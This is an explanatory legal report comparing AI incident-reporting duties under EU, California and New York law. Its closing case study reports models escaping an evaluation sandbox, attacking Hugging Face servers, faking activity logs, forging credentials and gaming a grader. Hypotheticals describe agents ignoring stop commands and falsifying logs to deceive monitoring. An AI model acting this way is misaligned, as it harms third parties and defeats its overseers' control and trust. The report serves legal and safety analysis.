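# Reporting Serious AI Incidents under EU, California and New York Deadlines

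## The three reporting regimes and the companies they bind

Companies that develop the most capable AI models must by law report certain serious incidents to public authorities. This duty began in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and it begins in New York on 1 January 2027. The regimes differ in what a developer must report, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts and which authority receives the report.

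One event can start several deadlines before anyone knows its cause. Suppose a hospital in Lyon runs part of its patient monitoring through an AI agent built on an American developer's model. One night the agent stops following its instructions, the monitoring fails and a patient dies. The developer hears of it in the morning. The fault may lie in the model, in the hospital's own software or with an intruder, and finding out could take weeks. The EU deadlines for such harms can be as short as two days. New York will allow 72 hours from a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred, and California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states also require an imminent-risk report within 24 hours if the incident threatens death or serious physical injury. These state rules may apply even though the patient died in France, because neither state's reporting section limits the duty to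 harm inside the state. The developer will probably have to send each authority an initial report before its engineers have found the cause.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with a voluntary Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 |
| Start | Duty: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
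| Who must report | Providers of systemic-risk models (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | All frontier developers (above 10^26) | All frontier developers (above 10^26) |
| Recipient | AI Office | Cal OES | New York office |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum fine for a missed report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |

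### The EU AI Act and the Code

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state. Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model (in full, a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk") to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that led to a harm listed in Article 3(49), such as a death. Providers must send reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

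The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The AI Office has discretion to exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it, according to a summary of the frontier AI laws (last updated in July 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Article 55 requires a provider to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. More exact deadlines appear in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which is voluntary. The Code describes steps a provider can take to meet the Act's general duties, and it sets a separate incident-reporting deadline for each kind of harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but signing is not conclusive proof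 of compliance.

Meta declined to sign the Code, but Article 55 still binds it. A provider outside the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Meta therefore has to design its own incident reporting procedure and persuade the Commission that it is fast and thorough enough. The Code's deadlines are the obvious benchmark, though they do not bind Meta. Signatories have ten days to report a death, so a company that took a month would struggle to show that it had reported "without undue delay".

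During the duty's first year, the Commission could not impose fines for breaching it. METR gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the AI Office can enforce the rules. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission may fine a provider that breaches them intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, and at €20 billion it allows a fine of up to €600 million. In setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice, so signing one may reduce a fine, though nobody can yet say by how much. The Act also lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, as its strongest measure, call on the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

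### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A person or company that has trained such a model, or begun to train one, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

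Most of SB 53's obligations apply only to large frontier developers, but the reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in full, requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. Both states use that term for a reportable event and define it by four alternative tests. METR describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a *large* frontier developer that fails to report. A smaller company with a very big model therefore has a duty to report but faces no fine under SB 53 itself for ignoring it. Few companies are probably in this position, since few can pay for 10^26 operations without substantial revenue or a rich parent company, but a startup funded by investors could be.

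Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must run a reporting channel for developers and members of the public. The channel must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with foundation models below the frontier threshold.

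Cal OES reviews the reports but does not impose the fines. The state's Attorney General handles enforcement, according to the legislative digest in a copy of the bill posted by the law firm Sidley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that Cal OES also lacks broad power to write rules that would fill in the statute. If a term in SB 53 is unclear, developers may have to wait for the legislature or a court to settle it.

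### New York's RAISE Act

Much of the commentary on New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act describes its first version, which has since been amended. The legislature passed that version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing with legislators to change it. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the agreed changes on 6 January 2026 as a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that alters one the governor has just signed. The amendment passed the second chamber on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

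New York's amendment repeals the entire 2025 article and replaces it with a new one, according to the text published by the State Senate. *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, explains that the old version covered developers that had trained a frontier model with a compute cost above $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on such training. The new version instead uses California's tests of computing operations and revenue. The old list of safety incidents, set out in the National Law Review, included the theft or escape of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), critical failures of controls, and unauthorized use. The new definition is close to California's, and a theft of weights by itself counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

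New York also lowered its maximum fines. The earlier penalty section, preserved in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed up to $10 million. Under the current New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Attorney General can seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the announcement from the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, presents the $3 million figure as an increase. It is higher than California's maximum but far lower than the maximum in the bill Gounardes got through the legislature.

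The final text is stricter in one respect than the deal Hochul described in December. The signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), called for a report within 72 hours of the developer's *determination* that an incident had occurred. Under the enacted section, which appears in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer cannot extend the deadline simply by delaying its determination. The memorandum also would have allowed a developer to describe the limits of its own knowledge in its report if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. The enacted article does not expressly permit this, but nothing in it forbids it.

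Like California's law, New York's act requires every frontier developer to report incidents but allows fines only against large developers that fail to do so. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

New York also imposes more administrative requirements than California. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the New York office, the unit of the Department of Financial Services that carries out the act, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts for government inquiries. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change, and pay a share of the office's costs.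 The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, after a hearing and without the Attorney General going to court. This penalty is separate from the fine for a missed incident report.

Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that the state would begin in November to direct large developers to register, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026). The office, formally the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the act, which Cristy Phillips will head. The unit was still hiring then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026),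 so it may be thinly staffed when the first reports fall due.

The New York office can also write rules, and the act expressly lets it consider further reporting requirements, including requirements to report what happened after an incident. A developer that designs its procedures around the statute alone may have to revise them.

### Developers under all three regimes

A company falls under all three regimes if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, offers or will offer that model in the EU, and develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that the EU and state laws cover. The laws very probably cover Meta too. Its revenue is far above $500 million, so the only open question is whether it has trained a model above the states' threshold. New York will publish a list of the large developers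 that have filed disclosure statements, which should remove some of the doubt.

Because the thresholds differ by a factor of ten, a developer whose biggest model took 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, must report to the AI Office but not to California or New York. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, so the hospital in Lyon doesn't have to report to either state. Fine-tuning is less clear. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On that wording, a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model seems to fall outside the act.

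A company covered by all three regimes has to meet the duties of each. New York's act makes its obligations cumulative with those under other law, so a report to Cal OES does not satisfy the duty to report in New York. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine is several hundred times what either state can seek for a first violation. After a death, however, New York's deadline could expire a week before the Code's, so a legal team that is short of time and deals with the AI Office first because of the larger fine might miss it.

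Illinois will add a fourth set of duties on 1 January 2027, when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect on the same day as New York's law. The Illinois act, which became law in July 2026, is similar enough to California's that *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, treats the three state laws together. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and METR lists two recipients: the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the state's Attorney General. The 24-hour disclosure for imminent risks also applies in Illinois. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act's framework and transparency requirements. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

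## Which incidents must be reported

Under EU law, whether a developer must report an event depends mainly on the harm it caused. California and New York also consider how the harm came about, and they require developers to report a model deceiving them even if the deception harms nobody. The death in the Lyon hospital is very probably a serious incident under EU law, because a patient died and an AI agent's failure seems to have contributed. In the two states, the death must be reported only if the agent's failure was a "loss of control", a term that neither law defines.

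### The EU's list of harms

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" in the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations whose purpose is to protect fundamental rights
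- serious harm to property or to the environment

The Act does not specify how bad a harm must be to count as "serious". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a September 2026 news report, called the law not entirely clear on this point. The most detailed official reading is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). It covers a different duty, that of providers of high-risk AI systems such as those that screen job applicants, and expressly does not cover Article 55. But both duties use the same definition, so a developer of a systemic-risk model has good reason to start from the Commission's reading, although the AI Office may not apply it to models.

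The draft sets a fairly low bar for harm to health. Serious harm includes life-threatening illness, hospitalization and even temporary impairment of a body function, so a broken wrist would probably qualify. It also includes serious psychological disease, meaning one that prevents significant activities such as day-to-day functioning. This matters for chatbots, which can harm a user's mental health without any physical injury.

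The bar for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The European Commission's examples include equipment that must be rebuilt, contaminated water, patient records that cannot be reconstructed, and a power substation out of action for years. On this reading, a nine-hour power cut across a city is serious but not irreversible. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires operators to report severe disruptions even if service soon returns. A grid operator's NIS2 report should therefore prompt the developer to look closely at the incident, but it does not necessarily mean that the AI Act applies. If the developer still cannot tell whether the damage is permanent at the two-day deadline, the Commission advises it to send an initial report anyway.

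Article 3(49) attaches the word "serious" to every harm it lists except infringements of fundamental rights. Read literally, it could make one unlawful rejection of one job applicant a serious incident. The Commission instead considers an infringement reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and does so on a large scale, for example when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Without this limit, it argues, authorities would receive reports that call for no action. The policy is sensible, but a court could still conclude that the legislators left out "serious" on purpose.

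The draft is least helpful on property. Damage is serious if it leaves the property unfit for its intended use, and it should "in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". The 5% threshold adds little, because property that no longer works has usually lost far more of its value than that. It is also hard to apply to a company's own data and software, which may never have had a purchase price. The Commission also considers whether the loss is permanent, whether the property had cultural or historical importance, and how the loss affects people's livelihoods. For environmental damage, it uses criteria from existing EU environmental law, which cover the extent of the damage, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

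### Cybersecurity breaches under the Code

Article 3(49) covers AI *systems*, such as the agent in the hospital, but Article 55 binds the provider of the *model* inside the system. Under Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider that has signed the code must report when its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to any of the harms in Article 3(49) or to "a serious cybersecurity breach", which that article does not list.

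The new category expressly includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. The Code defines exfiltration as access to the weights or their transfer out of secure storage, whether by an unauthorized person or by the model itself. Under that definition, an intruder who opens the files without copying them has exfiltrated the weights. The Code does not specify when a breach is serious, but theft of a frontier model's complete weights would surely qualify.

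A signatory should treat a theft of weights as reportable even if it harms nobody, although the Code leaves room to argue otherwise. Its glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, and the Act's definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. A signatory could argue that a harmless theft is therefore not a serious incident, and that the Code's cybersecurity category only sets a deadline for breaches that also cause one of the harms in the Act's definition. But this reading would leave the Code's express mention of exfiltration almost without effect, because copying a file rarely injures anyone. It also conflicts with the Code's recitals, which call for an interpretation that serves the assessment and reduction of systemic risk.

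Meta, which did not sign the Code of Practice, has a better case for not reporting the theft of a model. Only the Act binds it, so it would have to report the theft only if it caused a harm listed in Article 3(49). The obvious candidate is "serious harm to property." Meta would have lost exclusive control of an asset worth billions, but the Commission's draft emphasizes lost usability, and Meta could still use a model that someone had copied. Meta may have to report the theft if the intruder also takes personal data on a large scale, because data protection is a fundamental right under the Charter.

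The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Signatories need not report a near miss by itself, though there are proposals to change that. They do use information about near misses in their risk assessments, and if they detect a pattern connected with an actual serious incident, they include it in their report. The consultant Bas Hennis points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that the AI Act never uses the term "near miss". Companies may report more than the rules require, and Hennis suspects that OpenAI did so when it told the Commission that its agents had taken over a German wiki.

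### When a model is only indirectly involved

Several steps usually separate a model from the harm. In Lyon, the model produced an output, the agent acted on it, the monitoring failed, and the patient died. The European Commission applies a "but for" test: an incident caused the harm if the harm would not have happened as it did without the incident. A human decision in between does not rule out causation. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system indirectly harms a patient when it misreads a medical image and a doctor who relies on it chooses the wrong treatment.

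In the hospital example, the agent's failure caused the death if staff could have saved the patient with working monitoring, but not if the patient would have died at the same hour anyway. Doctors and engineers could need weeks to find out, which is longer than the Code allows. A signatory must therefore report by the relevant deadline if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model contributed to the death. The Code attaches no percentage to this phrase. Logs showing that the agent stopped responding shortly before the death should be enough, but the hospital's use of the model alone should not.

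The Commission's draft limits indirect causation to cases in which people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This limit suits a system with one stated purpose, such as reading X-rays. It excludes much less when applied to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. Developers of such models also publish long accounts of the misuse they expect, from malware to biological weapons, so they would struggle to call many harmful uses unforeseeable.

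Deliberate misuse may not count as an incident under the draft, which describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. Suppose a poisoner asks a model for advice, the model gives accurate advice and someone dies. The developer could say that nothing deviated, because the model did what the user asked. But if the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests, giving the advice was itself a failure. Under the Code, the model's "involvement" is enough, even without a malfunction. The argument that nothing deviated would be a poor one to make after a death, but it is still open to a developer because the Act's definition prevails over the Code.

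### The four tests in California and New York

Both the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the New York definitions published by Public.Law set out four tests for a critical safety incident. An event that meets any one of them is reportable:

- The weights test: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
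- The catastrophe test: harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The control test: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- The deception test: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

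The catastrophe and deception tests both depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

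- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Some risks do not count even if they are this large. The laws exclude information in a model's output that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. The other source must be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too. The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. California adds that a fall in the value of equity is not property damage.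 Without that rule, an incident that only frightened investors might have counted if it reduced a company's market value by $1 billion.

These definitions have the same wording in California and New York, apart from punctuation, paragraph numbering and how figures are written ("50 people" in California, "fifty people" in New York). A developer can therefore decide once whether an event is serious enough for both states, even though the deadlines differ. The definitions may not always mean the same thing in both states, since the New York office can issue rules and courts in each state can interpret the same words differently. For example, courts could interpret the list of crimes using their own state's criminal law, and the two states define assault differently. This difference should seldom matter, because the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion would still apply.

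SB 53 has a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident" near the end, in the part that protects whistleblowers. There the weights test covers damage to or loss of property as well as injury, and the models need not be above the frontier threshold. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, because the protections cover staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. It does not extend the duty to report. If anything, it supports the narrower reading of that duty, because the California Legislature included property loss from stolen weights here but left it out of the definition used for reporting.

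### Unsettled terms in the state tests

Whether the Lyon death is reportable in California and New York depends on the meaning of "loss of control". On a broad reading, people have lost control of a model when it acts against their instructions and they cannot stop it in time. The hospital's agent may well meet that definition. On a narrow reading, the model must actively resist control, for example by disabling a shutdown command or copying itself to another server, so an agent that only malfunctioned would not qualify.

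The wording somewhat supports the broad reading. In defining catastrophic risk, both states refer to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, so the legislators had a phrase for active evasion and used a different one here. But reading the control test too broadly would make almost every fatal software fault involving a frontier model a critical safety incident, and the bill's backers did not describe it that way. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a briefing for California senators before their final vote, quotes the bill author's office on "carefully defined" incidents and a coalition of supporters on a "tightly defined set". SB 53 itself, however, requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Until a rule or a judgment settles the matter, it is prudent to report a death or injury if an agent disregarded its instructions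 and the people responsible for it could not stop it in time.

The catastrophe test may not cover some deadly attacks. Suppose a terrorist group gets expert-level help from a frontier model, makes a nerve agent and kills twelve people. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. On the more natural reading, such a risk materializes only when the harm passes that threshold, so twelve deaths are too few. No other test applies, because nobody gained unauthorized access to the weights, nobody lost control of the model, and it did not deceive its developer. The attack would be a serious incident in the EU, where one death is enough, but on that reading neither California nor New York would require a report.

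On another reading, the risk materializes as soon as the dangerous scenario occurs. A nerve-agent attack that could have killed hundreds would then be enough, and any harm it caused would count. This reading would make the test far more useful as a warning, and California's rule of liberal construction favors it. But it strains the words, because the risk was of mass casualties and there were none. A developer in this position would be foolish to delay reporting while its lawyers debated which reading was right.

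There are two smaller doubts about the same test. The harm must arise from "a single incident", and it is unclear whether thousands of small frauds by one model, totaling $1.2 billion, count as one incident. The risk must also have been foreseeable, which, read literally, excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen. But a developer that used this defense after 60 deaths would draw attention to what its own risk assessments had missed.

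### Deception and the exception for evaluations

The deception test is the only one of the four that does not require harm, but its other conditions are strict. The model must deceive its *developer*, not just a customer, and must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Falsified activity logs may meet this second condition, but a false answer to an employee's question about history does not. The model's purpose will often be hard to establish. The best evidence is likely to be its written reasoning, or a pattern of concealing only the actions that a monitor would flag.

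Without the exception for evaluations, developers would have to file many reports about safety research, because researchers routinely try to get models to deceive their overseers. The exception depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit. Suppose a team is testing how well a model can hack and finds that it has altered its logs to hide a forbidden shortcut. The exception does not seem to apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking. It also does not apply when the model behaves this way during ordinary coding work inside the company. Developers would do well to record the purpose of each evaluation before they run it, since a purpose recorded afterwards is unlikely to convince anyone.

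Most everyday deception will not meet the last condition, that it demonstrate *materially increased* catastrophic risk. Neither law specifies a baseline for that increase, but the developer's most recent risk assessment is the sensible one. If the developer concluded in that assessment that a model could not hide its actions from the monitoring system, and the model then does so for a week, the risk is materially higher than the developer believed. The risk has probably changed little if a model falsely tells an engineer that its code passed every test and the assessment already described this behavior.

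The EU has no equivalent. The Code defines deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including a model's attempts to undermine oversight. But deception is not on the list of reportable harms, so it must be reported only if it leads to one of them, for example if the model uses deception to copy out its own weights.

### Models not yet on the EU market

Developers often use new models internally before they release them. Internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to a METR figure cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The state definitions cover these models because they include a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. But they may not yet cover a model halfway through its first training run, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26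 operations.

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU duties apply to a model before its release, with respectable arguments on both sides. The argument that they don't apply begins with the Act's scope. Article 2(1)(a) covers AI *systems* that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before market release. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act.

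Pistillo finds the best answer to this in recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Companies usually build a model into a tool, such as a coding agent or a research assistant, before using it internally. Once employees in a Dublin office, for example, start using that tool, the model inside it would be covered. The argument is weaker if everyone who uses the tool works outside the EU and none of its output is used in the EU.

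A more direct argument is that internal business use is itself a way of placing a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support this by listing use in internal processes as an example. Pistillo is less convinced by this argument because "placing on the market" would then mean almost the same as "putting into service", which the Act treats as a separate concept.

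Recital 97 exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exception should rarely matter for incident reporting, because an event that kills or injures someone affects that person's rights. Recital 97's greater weakness is that, like any recital, it can help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

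The Code reduces the uncertainty for signatories but doesn't remove it. They have committed to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code's definition of a model includes its different versions. The commitment therefore probably covers an unreleased version of a model already on sale, perhaps one without safeguards. It is less help with an entirely new model because, as Pistillo notes, what a provider owes for a covered model before its release is a separate question from whether a model that nobody outside the provider has used is covered at all. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models from an internal test reportable under the Act, but warn that future incidents may not be.

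### Five events under both tests

The EU and state tests each cover incidents that the other does not. The EU test covers a single death through bad medical advice, large-scale discrimination in hiring and, for signatories of the Code, a theft of weights that injures nobody. California and New York don't require reports of these. The state test covers deception that has not yet harmed anyone. It also covers minor injuries, because the weights and control tests require only "bodily injury", whereas the EU requires *serious* harm to health. If an agent beyond anyone's control bruises a worker's arm, the states require a report and the EU probably does not. Although the EU test looks broader, a developer whose incident falls outside it must therefore still check the state test.

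In the five invented events below, the developer has signed the Code and each model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Every model is on the EU market except the one in the fourth event.

| Event | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a model's weights. There are no injuries. | Report. The Code lists exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. | No report. The weights test requires death or bodily injury. |
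| A user dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. | Report if the developer finds, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that the conversations contributed to the death. | Probably no report. One death is far below the catastrophe threshold, and harmful answers are not clearly a loss of control. |
| An agent sends faulty commands to a power grid. A city has no electricity for nine hours, but there are no injuries and the equipment survives. | Probably no report, because the disruption is reversible. The developer should send an initial report if it cannot yet rule out permanent damage. | No report, unless property losses exceed $1 billion and the model did one of the things listed under catastrophic risk. |
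| An unreleased model that writes code inside the company falsifies its logs to deceive the developer's monitoring. | No report. There is no listed harm, so this is at most a near miss, even if the Act covers the model. | Report if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It took place outside any evaluation. |
| A warehouse agent ignores repeated commands to stop, and a robot under its direction breaks a worker's wrist. | Report. A temporary loss of function in the wrist is probably serious harm to health. | Report. The injury need not be serious, and ignoring repeated commands is a loss of control on all but the narrowest reading. |

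The suicide is the hardest of these to classify under the state laws. A lawyer for the family might argue that a chatbot that ignored its developer's safety rules was out of control, and this argument could succeed on a very broad reading of the control test. The developer would reply that the user could have closed the conversation at any time and the company could have switched off the model. The developer is probably right legally, but this shows that the state tests have little to do with the harms chatbots may cause to individual users.

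Other answers depend on facts that may emerge later. If the thief uses the stolen weights months afterwards to attack an ambulance service, and a patient dies because no ambulance comes, the theft has arguably "resulted in" a death. The theft, which the developer had correctly left unreported in California and New York, would then become reportable in both. If the agent caused the outage by breaking into the grid operator's network, the event is a cyberattack, and the Code's cybersecurity category can apply even though the power came back. Someone in a city without electricity for nine hours may well have been relying on a ventilator at home. The developer should ask whether anyone died this way before it closes the file, because one such death would make the outage a serious incident in the EU however quickly the power returned.

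## How the rules applied to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the European Commission about the breach, but an official at Cal OES said it fell below the threshold for a report under SB 53. The official was right about three of the state's four tests for a reportable incident, but it is much less clear whether the breach met the fourth, which concerns deception.

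### What happened, and when OpenAI knew

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without general internet access. The models escaped and searched for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a smaller part.

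On 10 July the agents found exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Starting the next day, they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for its messaging platform. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's.

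People at OpenAI learned of the problem in stages:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet.
- On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff closed the gaps they knew of, and the evaluations resumed.
- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the evaluation.
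- On 20 July, investigators connected the activity with the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Outsiders cannot easily check this. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the models behaved, but the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company responded. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the signs in May and the alert on 19 July.

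On 21 July, OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its models' role (OpenAI, 2026). It had already told the Commission. On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed it of incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, 2026). The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", so these may have been briefings rather than formal incident reports. An OpenAI spokesperson also said the company had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It is unclear whether those authorities included Cal OES.

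### The breach under California's four tests

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but it does not determine whether this incident was reportable. Cal OES's interpretation is also not final, because the Attorney General enforces the act and a court would interpret it independently.

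The weights test does not apply. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI does not report that they reached any model's weights, and nobody was hurt. The catastrophe test is not met either. Autonomous cyberattacks are listed under catastrophic risk, but this one injured nobody and Hugging Face's losses were far below $1 billion.

The incident fails the control test only because nobody was injured. On any sensible reading, OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had left their sandbox, attacked another company and broken back into OpenAI's own network. The legislature chose to exclude such cases. A September 2025 California Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". A court could hardly interpret the act to include harmless incidents in those categories,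 even under its rule of liberal construction.

The remaining test, deception, requires no harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied it to the July breach and found each element of the test uncertain. At that point the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI disclosed that they had forged administrator credentials for one of its internal systems.

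Forging credentials is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and here it defeated one of OpenAI's controls. The company could reply that fooling software is hacking, not deception "against the frontier developer". The faked logs are better evidence of such deception if the agents produced them to mislead OpenAI's staff or monitoring. But the agents quite possibly faked them only to satisfy the program that graded the test, which would make the logs weaker evidence. OpenAI found that the agents often reasoned about how to pass the grader.

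The law's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception test, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. That is narrower than KQED implied when it reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. It could argue that forging credentials is a form of hacking, but it wanted the models to attack the software in the evaluation, not OpenAI's own infrastructure. The exception also does not cover any deception during the training runs of May and June, since those were not evaluations.

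The last condition is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy, because the breach did little financial damage and was far from causing mass casualties. But the autonomous cyberattack and the escape from the developer's control are both on the statutory list of catastrophic dangers. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that the breach revealed no new risk, because it called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

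OpenAI's best argument is that the danger came from the unusual conditions of the test. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. But the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own use of its models, and OpenAI had chosen the test conditions.

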